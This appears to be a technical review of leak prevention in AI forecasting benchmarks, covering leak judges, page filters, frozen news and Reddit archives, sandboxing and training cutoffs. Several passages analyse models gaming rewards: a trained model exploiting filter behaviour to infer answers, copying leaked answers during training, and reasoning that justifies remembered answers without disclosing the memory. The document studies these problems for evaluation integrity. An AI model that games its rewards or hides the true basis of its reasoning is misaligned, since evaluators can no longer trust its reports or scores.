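The AIA Forecaster limits its searches by date and excludes some web addresses, but no second model screens the results before the agents read them. Instead, Alur and colleagues have a judge look for leaks of later information after the forecast is made. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the forecast and its reasoning, and can search the web to check when something became known.

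In one example of what the judge has to find, an agent asked a search service about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, with a date limit of 21 July 2024. The service's answer included the share price from 23 July 2025, taken from a live price display on a web page.

People then checked 502 of the judge's decisions by hand:

| | Real leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 16 | 65 |
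| Judge did not flag it | 9 | 412 |

The judge's precision is 16 out of 81, or about 20%, and its recall is 16 out of 25, or 64%. Alur and colleagues describe the judge as a high-recall detector, but it missed more than a third of the leaks in this sample. The many false alarms may come partly from the prompt, which begins with the statement that the forecast was very confident and turned out to be correct.

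They then use these figures to estimate how common leaks are among all 4,411 responses, of which the judge flagged 236. With precision $P$, recall $R$ and $F$ flags:

$$\text{caught} = P \cdot F \approx 47, \qquad \text{missed} = \text{caught}\left(\frac{1}{R}-1\right) \approx 26, \qquad \frac{47+26}{4411} \approx 1.65\%$$

This result can't be right if the sample is representative of flagged and unflagged responses. People found leaks in 9 of 421 responses that the judge did not flag, or 2.1%. Flagged responses contain leaks more often, so the overall rate must be above 2.1%.

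The error comes from the recall figure. Flagged responses made up 16% of the sample but only 5.35% of all responses. Including extra flagged responses raises the number of caught leaks in the sample without raising the number of missed ones, so recall looks better than it is. The leak rates within the flagged and unflagged groups do not have this problem. Weighting each by the group's true share gives

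$$0.0535 \times 0.198 + 0.9465 \times 0.0214 \approx 3.1\%$$

This is nearly twice the published estimate and implies that the judge's recall over all responses was only about 34%. With only nine missed leaks as data, any value from about 2% to 5% is plausible.

Alur and colleagues also tested whether leaks affected their results. The Brier score was 0.1159 with all responses and 0.1161 after they removed every flagged one. In what they call the worst case, they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on every question with at least five flags, and the score rose to 0.1166.

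These small changes suggest that the leaks the judge found had little effect on the scores. But both tests leave in the leaks that the judge missed, and the "worst case" also leaves questions with one to four flags unchanged. If 3.1% of forecasts leaked and each improved by 0.134, the gain that El Lahib and colleagues measured with strongly leaking pages, the average score would improve by about 0.004. This rough estimate is small, but it is slightly more than the 0.0034 by which the AIA Forecaster beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench, a lead that was not statistically significant.

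The judge was more useful for exposing a failed test. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the system scored 0.1076 on 1,610 prediction-market questions (lower is better), beating the market price at 0.1106 and every other model in the comparison. The judge's analysis showed that 17% of the model's news queries had leaked later information, which affected 57% of the benchmark. Alur and colleagues call the result a mirage. Leak rates evidently depend on which model does the searching, so an audit of one model does not show that another is free of leaks.

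TimeSPEC, the system in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), checks a forecasting model's text as the model generates it. It tests individual claims against the forecast date, has the model rewrite text that contains later information, and bases the final answer only on claims that passed. This can also catch later facts from the model's training data, which no page filter can. But information about the outcome could still influence which older facts the model includes, and each of those facts would pass.

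### A filter that knows the answer

The Agentic Time Machine, built by Chai and colleagues, gives its filter the question, the forecast date and the correct answer. The filter blocks anything that states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date, and anything that shows signs of dating from after the forecast date. For a football match between Coventry and Leicester, it would remove a result titled "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from two days after the match.

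It works at two points:

1. When the agent searches, Kimi K2.5 checks the titles and short extracts, up to ten at a time. The program silently removes the results that fail.
2. When the agent opens a page, the more capable GPT-5.2 checks roughly the first 12,000 characters. If the page fails, the agent receives a message that access is restricted.

The second check is necessary because a harmless extract can lead to a page that contains the answer. A page with a missing or uncertain date passes this check unless its text reveals the answer.

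Chai and colleagues ran five models on their 61 FutureX questions with and without the filter. The table gives the weighted scores, out of 100:

| Model | Open web | With the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1 | 35.0 | −34.1 |
| GLM-5 | 67.5 | 30.9 | −36.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.4 | 33.1 | −31.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 27.1 | −33.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 47.8 | 22.8 | −25.0 |

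The drop of 25 to 37 points shows that the models had been looking up many of the answers. One question asked for the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026. Without the filter, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs. With the filter, its answers were between $250.90 and $252.40.

However, the drop does not show how much the filter adds to an ordinary date limit, because the comparison runs had unrestricted access to the web. The drop also includes any points the models lost because the filter blocked clean pages.

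To measure the filter's errors, Chai and colleagues sampled 150 outputs from each tool in one run. The labels were made without knowledge of the filter's decisions:

| | Leaks blocked | Leaks missed | Clean items blocked | Clean items kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search outputs | 24 | 2 | 4 | 120 | 86% | 92% |
| Opened pages | 41 | 0 | 14 | 95 | 75% | 100% |

The filter caught all 41 leaks in the sample of opened pages, but with so few leaks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. A quarter of the pages it blocked contained no leaks.

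One of the two misses shows that the filter can fail even when it has the answer. The question was which film would lead a weekly box-office chart, and the answer was *Hoppers*. The filter had both the forecast date and the film's title, but it still let through an extract about the box office of 13–15 March 2026 that named *Hoppers* first, from a search result dated 2019. Chai and colleagues explain that the filter missed the date in the page's address and did not account for the weekly chart reflecting the previous weekend.

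They also describe a clean page that the filter blocked. Two days before the Academy announced the 2026 Oscar nominations, the magazine *Variety* published its final predictions, which correctly included *Bugonia* for Best Picture. The filter blocked the article because it strongly implied the correct answer, although anyone could have read it before the forecast date.

### A reviewer that knows neither question nor answer

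In FABench, Wang and colleagues give the reviewer only the forecast date and the page, including its address, title and stated date. The reviewer is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, set to a low level of reasoning effort. A web result goes through these steps:

1. The program downloads the page and discards the title, extract and date that the search engine supplied.
2. It rejects prediction-market sites and replaces Wikipedia articles with their last revision before the forecast date.
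3. The reviewer marks menus, advertisements, live displays and lists of recommended articles, and the program removes them.
4. The reviewer judges whether the remaining text was public before the forecast date. If this is unclear, it can run two searches and read up to three other pages, which the forecaster never sees.
5. The program withholds the page if it contains later information or if its timing remains unclear.
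6. If the page passes, the forecaster receives sentences copied from it and can open the cleaned text.

Step 3 would keep an article like the one about North Korea's missiles, whose only leak was in a list of related stories. But if a paragraph in the article itself contains later information, Wang and colleagues withhold the whole page rather than let the reviewer delete the paragraph, because the surrounding text might still reveal what happened.

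In October, the page at the ONS address for the monthly GDP bulletin would contain figures that were not public on 1 July, so the reviewer should withhold it. The forecaster then also loses the April figures, which it should be able to see, unless another page reports them.

In the runs that used only screened web search, the reviewer withheld 48,435 of 302,561 pages (16.0%) because they contained later information, counting a page each time a search returned it. The rate ranged from 13.1% to 20.5%, depending on which model wrote the queries. The forecaster's total loss is larger: in a sample of 700 forecasts that combined web search with the stored collection, 34% of the slots for web results stayed empty, presumably because some pages also had unclear timing, came from blocked sites or failed to load.

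The review cost about $1,200 across all runs. The main experiments include about 4,600 forecasts with web search, so it cost at most about 26 cents per forecast.

Wang and colleagues tested the reviewer by repeating 3,087 reviews with high reasoning effort. The two reviews agreed on 95.7% of the pages, and only 14 pages (0.5%) passed the original, quicker review but contained later information according to the repeat. This is weaker evidence than the hand-checked samples for the AIA Forecaster and the Time Machine, because the same model did both reviews and may have missed the same leaks twice.

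Comparing screened web search with FABench's stored collection, which holds only pages from before the forecast date, provides a separate check for leaks. Across the eight models, screened web search scored on average only 0.92 points higher on the Brier Index, equivalent to a difference of about 0.008 on the Brier score. Leaks on the scale found with date filters alone would probably have produced a larger gap. Wang and colleagues conclude that missed leaks appear to explain at most this small lead. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that clean web pages are at least as useful as the stored ones. If they were less useful, leaks could be hiding the difference.

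### Whether the filter should know the answer

The main criticism of the Time Machine comes from Wang and colleagues, who have an interest in the comparison because they present FABench as an alternative. They argue that a filter that is given the answer can remove a genuine forecast because the forecast turned out to be correct. Their evidence is the *Bugonia* case, which Chai and colleagues published themselves.

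The two kinds of filter can be written as functions that decide whether page $x$ passes:

$$\text{blind: } \phi(x, t_0) \qquad\qquad \text{answer-aware: } \phi(x, q, t_0, y)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $y$ is its outcome. Whether a given page passes can depend on $y$ if the filter is answer-aware, but not if it is blind.

Suppose ten critics publish predictions before the Oscar nominations, and six expect a certain film to be nominated. A forecaster who reads all ten might put the film's chances at 0.6. Now suppose the filter blocks half of the predictions that turned out to be correct. If the film is nominated, three predictions for it and four against it remain, and the forecaster says 0.43. If it is not, six for and two against remain, and the forecaster says 0.75. The filter moves the forecast away from the truth in both cases. If 0.6 was the right probability, the filter raises the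 expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.42.

The same pattern could also reveal the answer. A forecaster that knew how the filter worked could notice that predictions on one side were missing and favor that side. A model trained on many such questions and rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to do this. The Time Machine's message about restricted access would make this easier, because it shows the agent that a page failed the check. FABench instead returns the same error message for withheld, blocked and unavailable pages.

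Chai and colleagues defend strict blocking because they consider missing a leak more harmful than wrongly blocking a page. A missed leak can end the research at once because the forecaster already has the answer. If a page is wrongly blocked, the forecaster usually only needs to search again, since other pages contain the same information. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found similar predictions elsewhere.

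This is a good argument for blocking pages when in doubt, but not for giving the filter the answer, since FABench also blocks when in doubt without it. The argument also relies on the other pages getting through. If the filter blocks one prediction for being correct, it may well block similar ones for the same reason.

An answer-aware filter may catch leaks that a reviewer who hasn't seen the question would miss. If the question is whether a company will replace its chief executive by September, an undated staff page listing the new executive looks ordinary, and a blind reviewer has little reason to investigate it. A filter given the question and the answer would probably recognize the name. A summary that reveals the outcome by omitting an event is even harder to detect without knowing what is missing.

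A blind filter does not remove all bias. Wang and colleagues go too far in claiming that evidence screened by time alone cannot be biased toward or away from the outcome. If a product launches on schedule, publishers may update their previews with the news, and the reviewer then withholds them. If the launch is delayed without an announcement, the previews stay unchanged and pass the filter. Which pages remain therefore depends partly on the outcome, even though the reviewer doesn't know it.

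Nobody has run both kinds of filter on the same pages and compared the resulting forecasts, so the size of either bias is unknown. The *Bugonia* case shows that an answer-aware filter can remove legitimate evidence, but one case doesn't establish how often this happens. Some of the 14 clean pages that the Time Machine blocked in the sample may have failed for other reasons.

The blind filter is still the better choice for deciding what the forecaster reads, because its mistakes are less closely tied to the outcome. The answer is more useful in a later audit, like the one for the AIA Forecaster, where the judge can use it to look for subtle hints without changing the evidence behind the forecast.

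Filters also differ in how they treat undated pages. In another of the Time Machine's cases, the question was about the closing value of Japan's Nikkei share index on 23 January 2026. The filter blocked the pages with the answer but let through an undated LinkedIn post with a value from a different day. GPT-5.4 gave that value as its answer and was wrong. FABench's rule would probably have withheld the post, but it would also withhold undated pages that are good evidence.

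### Blocking pages that show the outcome

Some pages, most obviously the one named in the resolution rule, are so likely to give the answer that a program can block them without reading them. BLF blocks addresses in the question or its resolution rule if they might show the result, and it also blocks sites such as Polymarket. If the agent tries to open a blocked page, it gets an error message instead of the page's text.

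FABench blocks 14 prediction-market domains, mainly to keep the forecaster from seeing market prices. The program checks each address before and after any redirect, because an allowed address can redirect to a blocked site. Alur and colleagues also exclude pages that repeatedly leaked later information, including Wikipedia's chess rankings, historical weather tables and pages of share prices.

Blocking listed addresses takes little effort and is reliable, but other pages can still report the same outcome. A list that is too broad also removes good evidence. For the GDP question, blocking the whole ONS website would hide the August release, but also the June bulletins that a forecaster needs most. It is better to block only the August release and leave the other pages to the reviewer.

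### How small leak rates add up

Small leak rates add up over many search results, just as they do over LEAF's event descriptions. If each result leaks independently with probability $r$, the chance of at least one leak among $n$ results is $1-(1-r)^n$. At BLF's rate of 1.5%, the chance for 50 results is $1-0.985^{50}$, or 53%.

| Leak rate per result | 10 results | 50 results | 200 results |
|---|---|---|---|
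| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 53% | 95% |
| 3.1% | 27% | 79% | 99.8% |

Leaks tend to cluster in some topics rather than occur independently, so they affect fewer questions than the formula predicts. In Murphy's audit, 14 of the 76 questions with web searches (18%) had at least one flagged result. With about 18 kept results per question, the formula predicts 24%.

Most leaks also do not reveal the answer. On the 93 questions that El Lahib and colleagues used for forecasting, about one in five pages with later information contained strong evidence or the answer itself. If the same proportion holds after screening, a 1.5% leak rate means that about 0.3% of results contain a leak this strong, and 50 results have about a 14% chance of including at least one.

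The risk of a leak also differs between forecasters. In FABench runs that used only screened web search, about 205 results per question passed the review for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with 27 for Claude Opus 5.5. If each result independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking later information, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64% for DeepSeek and 13% for Claude. The true chances are lower because the counts include repeated pages. But missed leaks would still tend to favor the models that search most, which makes it harder to tell how much of their advantage comes from better research.

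## Searching a frozen archive instead of the live web

Screening the live web has to work on every page in every search. A frozen archive, a stored collection of documents that doesn't change, avoids most of that effort. The developers collect the documents and determine their dates once. The forecaster then searches the archive without internet access, so it can find only the documents the developers collected.

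| Archive | Contents | When the pages were collected | How the forecaster searches | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTF-2 | 8.7 million different web pages, about 10,100 per question | For each question, while it was open | Live Google results, limited to stored pages | End of the crawl |
| FutureSim | 7.36 million news articles from 141 outlets | Continuously, without regard to the questions | By words and meaning | Moves forward one day at a time |
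| Hindcast | 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments | In monthly batches | By meaning, plus direct look-ups | Time check on every post and comment |
| FABench, offline part | 20.1 million news captures and 684 Wikipedia revisions | News continuously, Wikipedia articles to suit the questions | By words | Capture or revision before the forecast date |

### Crawling while the question is open

The company FutureSearch gathers pages separately for each question, before anyone knows the answer. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with tens of thousands of pages per question. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended it to BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions from October 2025 that resolved by the end of that year. A typical agent reads only 5 to 20 pages in full per question, but the crawler stores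 several hundred pages for each one that an agent opens because nobody knows in advance which pages a future model will request.

Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, describe the crawler and the search tool, RetroSearch, that they built for a benchmark of web research tasks and that BTF-2 also uses. The crawler works as follows:

1. It searches for background on the subject.
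2. It uses the background to write several search strategies, each of which leads to more specific searches, and so on.
3. A scraping service downloads the pages that these searches found.
4. The program converts each page to plain text and stores both versions.

For a question about a strike at Nigerian universities, the background might lead to searches on earlier strikes, the union's demands and the education budget. Bosse and colleagues chose not to use an agent for the crawling because it would store the pages that agents tend to search for, which could favor similar systems in the test.

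A page collected before the outcome exists can't contain it. But a crawl takes time, which can make the forecast date imprecise. One BTF-2 question asked whether the Nigerian union ASUU would declare a new national strike of at least seven days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In the trace that Liptay and colleagues publish, the agent reads news from 19 October and refers to the situation on 21 October, six days after the period began. It gave a 72% probability that the union would declare such a strike. On 22 October the union suspended the warning strike already under way, and no new one followed.

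The agent didn't see the outcome, so this is a fair test of a forecast made on 21 October. But comparing that forecast with a market price from 15 October would be unfair, and one more day of crawling would have made the question much easier. Liptay and colleagues dropped questions where the timing of writing, crawling and resolution made them misleading. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the third edition, BTF-3. Each question has its own cutoff dates, and the server returns no documents from after those dates, whatever the agent requests.

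### News archives that exist before the questions

FutureSim and FABench both use CC-News, whose crawler saves news pages regardless of whether anyone plans to ask about them.

In FutureSim, Goel and colleagues use the archive to replay the news. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025 with about 7.12 million articles going back to January 2023. Another 244,000 arrive over the next 88 days, or roughly 2,800 a day. The agent searches the articles, revises its forecasts if needed, and then gives a command to move to the next day. Its search tool combines keywords with embeddings and returns five passages of about 400 words each.

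Goel and colleagues run each agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that controls which files a program can reach. The articles are in folders by date, and the agent can read only its own workspace and the folders up to the simulated day. Agents can run shell commands and read files directly, so if only the search tool had a date limit, an agent in a simulated January could open the folder for March. The sandbox also turns off web search and commands such as curl, which download pages from the internet.

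The simulation works in whole days, so an agent "on 8 February" can read articles published that evening. This is harmless for most questions. But news published on the day a question resolves may report the outcome, so the agent should have to commit to its forecast before it can read that day's articles.

Wang and colleagues built FABench's archive from English-language news pages and Wikipedia articles on the people, organizations and topics in the questions. BM25 retrieves candidate documents from both sources, and a program with fixed rules removes duplicates and reorders the rest. The results show the beginning of each document, and a separate tool returns the full text.

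FABench's standard setting fills half of each result list from the archive and half from screened web search. If a page turns up in both, the agent gets the archived copy, since its date needs no review.

### How Hindcast enforces its cutoff

A Reddit discussion that began before the forecast date can continue long after it, a problem that news articles mostly don't have. For example, if someone asks in January who will win the Super Bowl, the post passes a date check, but the comments from February name the winner.

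*HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) builds its archive from monthly dumps of 20 Reddit forums, covering January 2024 to January 2026. The archive contains 220,943 posts and about 18.1 million comments, each with an exact creation time. The forecaster searches the posts by meaning. It can then open a post or comment, read a thread, or list what an author wrote earlier.

The archive is divided into monthly partitions. For a query $Q$, a forecast date $t_0$ and a desired number of results $k$, the search works like this:

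1. Select the partitions for all months up to and including the month of $t_0$. If the agent has set a start date, leave out the months before it.
2. In each selected partition, find the $k$ posts closest in meaning to $Q$, accepting only rows whose creation time is strictly earlier than $t_0$.
3. Merge the lists and return the $k$ closest posts overall.

For direct look-ups, the program skips the partitions, fetches the requested post, comment, thread or author history, and applies the same strict time check to every row. In the Super Bowl example, the agent would see the January post and its early comments, but no comments posted after $t_0$.

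If $P_m$ is the partition for month $m$ and $c_d$ the creation time of document $d$, a search can only return documents from

$$A_{t_0}=\{\,d\in P_m : m\le \text{month}(t_0),\; c_d<t_0\,\}$$

For a forecast date of 15 March 2025, for example, the program selects 15 partitions. The March partition also contains posts from later in the month, which the row check removes.

Ye and colleagues write that a leak through search would require both layers to fail on the same document, but this is true only of posts from April onwards. Only the row check protects against leaks of posts from late March, because the program has to search that partition anyway. The row check is therefore the main safeguard, and the partitions mainly save time. A typical search takes 0.14 seconds with 3 partitions and 0.84 seconds with all 25.

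The published experiments did little to test either layer. For most markets, Ye and colleagues set the forecast date to 31 January 2026, the last day of the archive, so the archive held almost nothing later to exclude.

A subtler problem comes from the data cleaning, which removed everything with a voting score below 5 and posts with fewer than three comments. A new post has no comments and hardly any votes, so these counts must have been recorded some time after posting. Events after $t_0$ could therefore influence whether a post written just before $t_0$ stayed in the archive. For example, a correct prediction might reach a score of 5 only after it came true, while a wrong one stayed at 2 and was removed. The effect is probably small, since most posts get their votes quickly, but checking creation times can't detect it.

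### Old pages in today's order

BTF-2's search tool lets later information back in through the ranking. RetroSearch imitates Google so that agents behave as they would on the live web. Bosse and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Send the agent's query to Google as it is today.
2. Look for a stored copy of each result, first in the company's own database and then in other archives such as Common Crawl.
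3. Remove results without a stored copy.
4. Have a small model write a new extract from the beginning of each stored page.
5. Return the results in Google's format.

The later steps replace the live text and Google's extracts, but they leave the order alone. As discussed earlier, pages can rise in a search ranking because later events made them important. With $T$ as the day of the test, $A$ as the archive, and $S_T(Q)$ as the pages that Google returns that day, the two approaches to ranking are:

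$$\text{RetroSearch: } d\in A\cap S_T(Q),\ \text{ordered by } \text{rank}_T(Q,d)$$

$$\text{FABench: } d\in A_{t_0},\ \text{ordered by } \text{score}(Q,d\mid A_{t_0})$$

In FABench, both the documents and the word counts used to score them come from before the forecast date. RetroSearch also returns old documents, but their order is set when the search is run. BTF-2's questions had all resolved by the end of 2025, and Liptay and colleagues tested models released in 2026, so those models' searches used rankings from after the outcomes.

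Another BTF-2 question shows how this could matter. Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a circular economy bill without holding it. In September 2025, industry groups attacked the text, and two weeks later negotiators reached an agreement meant to address their complaints. The house approved the bill on 29 October. After that, other sites had more reason to link to reports of the agreement than to reports of the complaints. A search in 2026 could therefore rank the agreement first, even though the archive held both stories with the right dates.

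In this case, the agent still gave the bill only a 30% chance after 17 searches, so any help from the ranking clearly wasn't decisive. But one question is weak evidence of how the ranking affected the other 1,416.

The live search also limits which archived pages an agent can find. A page that has since disappeared from Google won't show up, even if the archive has a copy. If later articles take up eight of the ten places in the live results, only two archived pages can remain. A very short list might suggest to the agent that something important happened afterwards. Wang and colleagues add that the same query can return different results in different runs, which weakens one of the main reasons for freezing the pages.

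Bosse and colleagues acknowledge the possible leak but assume that its effect is minimal. They take no steps against it and say they intend to study it. The assumption is reasonable for their original benchmark, where a typical task is to find the number of medical device recalls. It is harder to defend for forecasting, where evaluators should worry about even a slight preference for articles that turned out to be right. FutureSearch recognizes the problem in *Backtesting with LLMs*, which rejects date-limited Google searches partly because the selection of results can leak, but the company still describes RetroSearch as beginning with a live query.

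Nobody has published a measurement of this leak. Liptay and colleagues count it in favor of their method that agents in their archive forecast more accurately than earlier agents with live web access. But a leak would also improve accuracy, so this result doesn't rule one out. The best forecasts from research summaries gathered on the live web were about as accurate as those of the best archive agent. This is better evidence against a large leak, which would probably have given the archive agent a clear lead, although the two used different models.

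The problem matters less for comparing models, because they all use the same search tool. But a model that relies heavily on the top results could benefit more than others, and a model tested later receives results that were ranked later.

Ranking articles within the archive removes the leak, but the search engine is weaker. Unlike Google, BM25 doesn't take a site's quality into account. FutureSim and Hindcast use embeddings, whose scores depend only on the query and the document, so adding later articles to the collection can't change them. But the embedding model may have learned from later text. A model trained in 2021 might place "Wuhan" close to "pandemic" in a search simulating 2018. The safest choice is an embedding model older than the forecast date.

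### What the forecaster cannot find

Chai and colleagues object that a frozen archive is a small, selected part of what was available on the forecast date, and that searching it differs from searching the live web. In their notation, $\mathcal{E}_t$ is everything an agent could have reached at time $t$, and the archive is a subset:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{frozen}}\subset\mathcal{E}_t$$

It is hard to tell whether pages missing from a frozen archive would have changed a forecast. Liptay and colleagues ran their strongest agent eight times on 200 difficult questions, and on 89 of them all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. They suggest that the archive may have lacked critical information, the question may have been too hard for the agent, or something unlikely may have happened, but they can't tell which. Running the agent again on the same archive can't recover a missing page, though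 an agent with live web access could still look for it.

Evidence can seem to be missing from the archive when the agent's queries failed to find it. Brazil's government had a strong reason to get the circular economy bill passed because the country was about to host the UN climate conference COP30, but none of the agent's 17 queries mentioned the conference or the climate. A second run found the connection in the archive with a broader query, though it still gave the bill only a 35% chance of passing.

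The archives' builders answer the general objection with comparisons. Bosse and colleagues found that agents did research tasks about as well with RetroSearch as with the live web. Wildman and colleagues report that forecasts made in their archive were comparable to live forecasts on open questions. Wang and colleagues found that their archive alone gave most of the accuracy gain they got from using the archive and the web together. These averages can hide gaps in particular fields. FABench's archive was weaker on technology, health and culture. Wang and colleagues suggest that the decisive pages in those fields often come from companies and regulators, whose sites a news crawler doesn't visit.

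News coverage has gaps too. Bosse and colleagues use Common Crawl only as a fallback because, they say, most news sources block its crawler. That is a concern for FutureSim and FABench, which both depend on the same organization's news crawl. An archive of millions of articles can still lack the one newspaper that covers a court case closely. FutureSearch's own crawls avoid this particular restriction and include some datasets, government filings and analyst reports as well as news.

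Wang and colleagues criticize BTF-2 because someone has to write the questions and start crawling before the events happen. A team that decides in December to test forecasts from July can't go back and collect July's web. It also can't add questions on topics that nobody crawled, so BTF-2 will keep its lean towards policy, geopolitics and the economy. With a standing news archive, a team can choose both the date and the questions afterwards. Wang and colleagues have already used their workflow for a second forecast date, 1 March 2026.

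Liptay and colleagues accept that their method needs a new benchmark every so often as models' training cutoffs advance. FutureSearch automates this work and keeps doing it. BTF-3 grew from 1,907 questions to 2,386 during 2026, with forecast dates in late April and May. Planning ahead mostly adds to the running costs of a company that crawls continuously, but it is a real obstacle for everyone else, for whom a standing archive is more practical.

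Hindcast is deliberately narrower than the other archives. Ye and colleagues chose forums on many subjects so that no topic would have an unfair advantage, but they concede that the archive is mostly in English and has little on regional politics and smaller companies. The archive is a replaceable part of their code, so another team could apply the same cutoff rule to a different collection, as long as every document has a reliable creation time.

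Archives are also awkward to share. Ye and colleagues release the identifiers of posts and the code to rebuild the collection, but not the text. Wang and colleagues plan to do much the same for their news captures and Wikipedia revisions. Anyone repeating the experiments therefore needs the original dumps to stay available. FutureSearch has published BTF-2's questions with enough research to forecast them offline. This is enough to test a model's judgment, but testing how well an agent searches requires the full archive and its search tool.

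### Training a model on archived news

Developers also use archives to train forecasters through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. This requires a huge number of forecasts with known outcomes. Live questions arrive too slowly to provide them, and screening the web for every attempt would be expensive. An archive can supply the same dated evidence as often as needed.

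In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a frozen archive to build OpenForesight, a training set of questions generated from news articles. Each question has a short answer, such as a name, reported in its source article. The program retrieves related passages from a stored collection of CC-News and gives them to the model, which answers and states a probability. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct and how well the probability fits the result.

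The passages have to date from at least a month before the question resolves. If $r$ is the resolution date and $c_d$ the date of document $d$, then:

$$c_d \le r - 1\ \text{month}$$

The gap helps because a resolution date taken from an article can be too late. An article from 20 June may mention an appointment that a ministry announced on 5 June. Retrieving everything up to 19 June could give the model the original announcement, but with the one-month gap, retrieval stops at 20 May. The gap doesn't help if the news came out before that cutoff. Goel and colleagues list more reliable resolution dates among the improvements they made when they adapted the method for FutureSim. The gap also means the model gets no practice with news from the last few weeks before an event, which is often the most informative.

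A leak does more damage in training than in a test. In a test, it makes one score too high. In training, it changes what the model learns to do. The scoring rule that Goel and colleagues use in FutureSim shows why. A forecaster who gives one answer with probability $p$ receives

$$R=\begin{cases}1-(1-p)^2 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -p^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If a model assigns probability $p$ to an answer that has probability $q$ of being correct, its expected reward is $2pq-p^2$. This is highest at $p=q$, where it equals $q^2$. A model that is right 30% of the time and assigns its answers a probability of 0.3 therefore receives an average reward of 0.09, while a model that copies the correct answer from a leaked article and assigns it a probability of 1 receives the maximum reward of 1.

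Suppose 5% of the training questions come with such an article. A model that learns to spot and copy the answers raises its average reward from 0.09 to $0.95\times0.09+0.05\times1$, or about 0.136. To gain as much by forecasting better, it would have to be right about 37% of the time on every question, up from 30%. Copying is far easier to learn than better forecasting, so the model would probably learn to copy first. OpenForesight's extra reward for correct answers strengthens the incentive to copy.

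In OpenForesight, the program chooses the passages, so a leak would mainly teach the model to trust any text that sounds like a report of the outcome. A model that writes its own queries could also learn to search for such reports, such as by adding "winner announced" to a query about an election. Neither habit helps with a real forecast, because the report doesn't exist yet. The model might do worse than before, because it could mistake a confident prediction for the result.

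Weak leaks become more serious for the same reason. An untrained agent may largely ignore whether an article is listed first or fifth. But if later events influenced the ranking so that the top result was right slightly more often, thousands of rewarded attempts could teach a model to trust the top result. A ranking like RetroSearch's is therefore riskier for training than for testing, and developers who train search agents should rank documents using only information from before the forecast date.

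## Leaks through the model's memory and the choice of questions

Even a search tool that returned only pages from before the forecast date would not guarantee a fair backtest. The model may have learned the outcome during training, and the question itself may reveal the answer.

### Loose training cutoffs

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users when a model's answers become unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that the cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model knows nothing newer. The date may describe only the main body of training text. Developers later fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples, such as people's ratings of its answers, which can be more recent.

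The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked for the date of President Biden's 2023 meeting with Xi Jinping, it said there was no record of one. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. The press had already reported plans for the meeting in October, so the model could have guessed the day, and its answer doesn't prove a leak. But the change in its answer shows that asking a model what it knows is a poor test, since the answer can depend on what the tester says about its cutoff.

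Facts from after a model's training cutoff can also enter through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The system prompt for Anthropic's chat service reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as the company changes neither the model nor its system prompt afterwards. Paleka and colleagues suggest using it, or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. FABench's forecast date of 1 July 2026 is about two months after GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff but two months before its release, so the test is fair only if the stated cutoff is roughly right. But for a model released in October 2026, using the release date would leave only questions that opened and resolved within the following weeks.

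### Telling a model to forget

If a model could ignore what it knows when asked to, developers would have years of extra test questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 resolved before all nine models' training cutoffs, and 276 were meant to have resolved after them. The researchers asked each question with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with and without a request to reason step by step. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on old and new questions.

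They did much better on the old ones. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

Three comparisons make it unlikely that the new questions were simply harder:

- The Metaculus community's early forecasts scored 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (The model scores probably come from runs without the instruction, since the gaps with it were smaller.)
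- On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached roughly the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a September cutoff, scored 0.204. The two were about equally good on questions that neither could know.
- Each model's score jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek.

Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reliably expose the problem. Some violations are obvious, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 1 that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications that came after the January limit. But an automated check found no information from after the limit in about 98% of the reasoning texts, and the gap remained.

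The gap was 0.086 for the three models that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to justify a remembered answer without mentioning the memory. This explanation is plausible but untested. The three models may remember more than the others, and the other group includes OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are also reasoning models.

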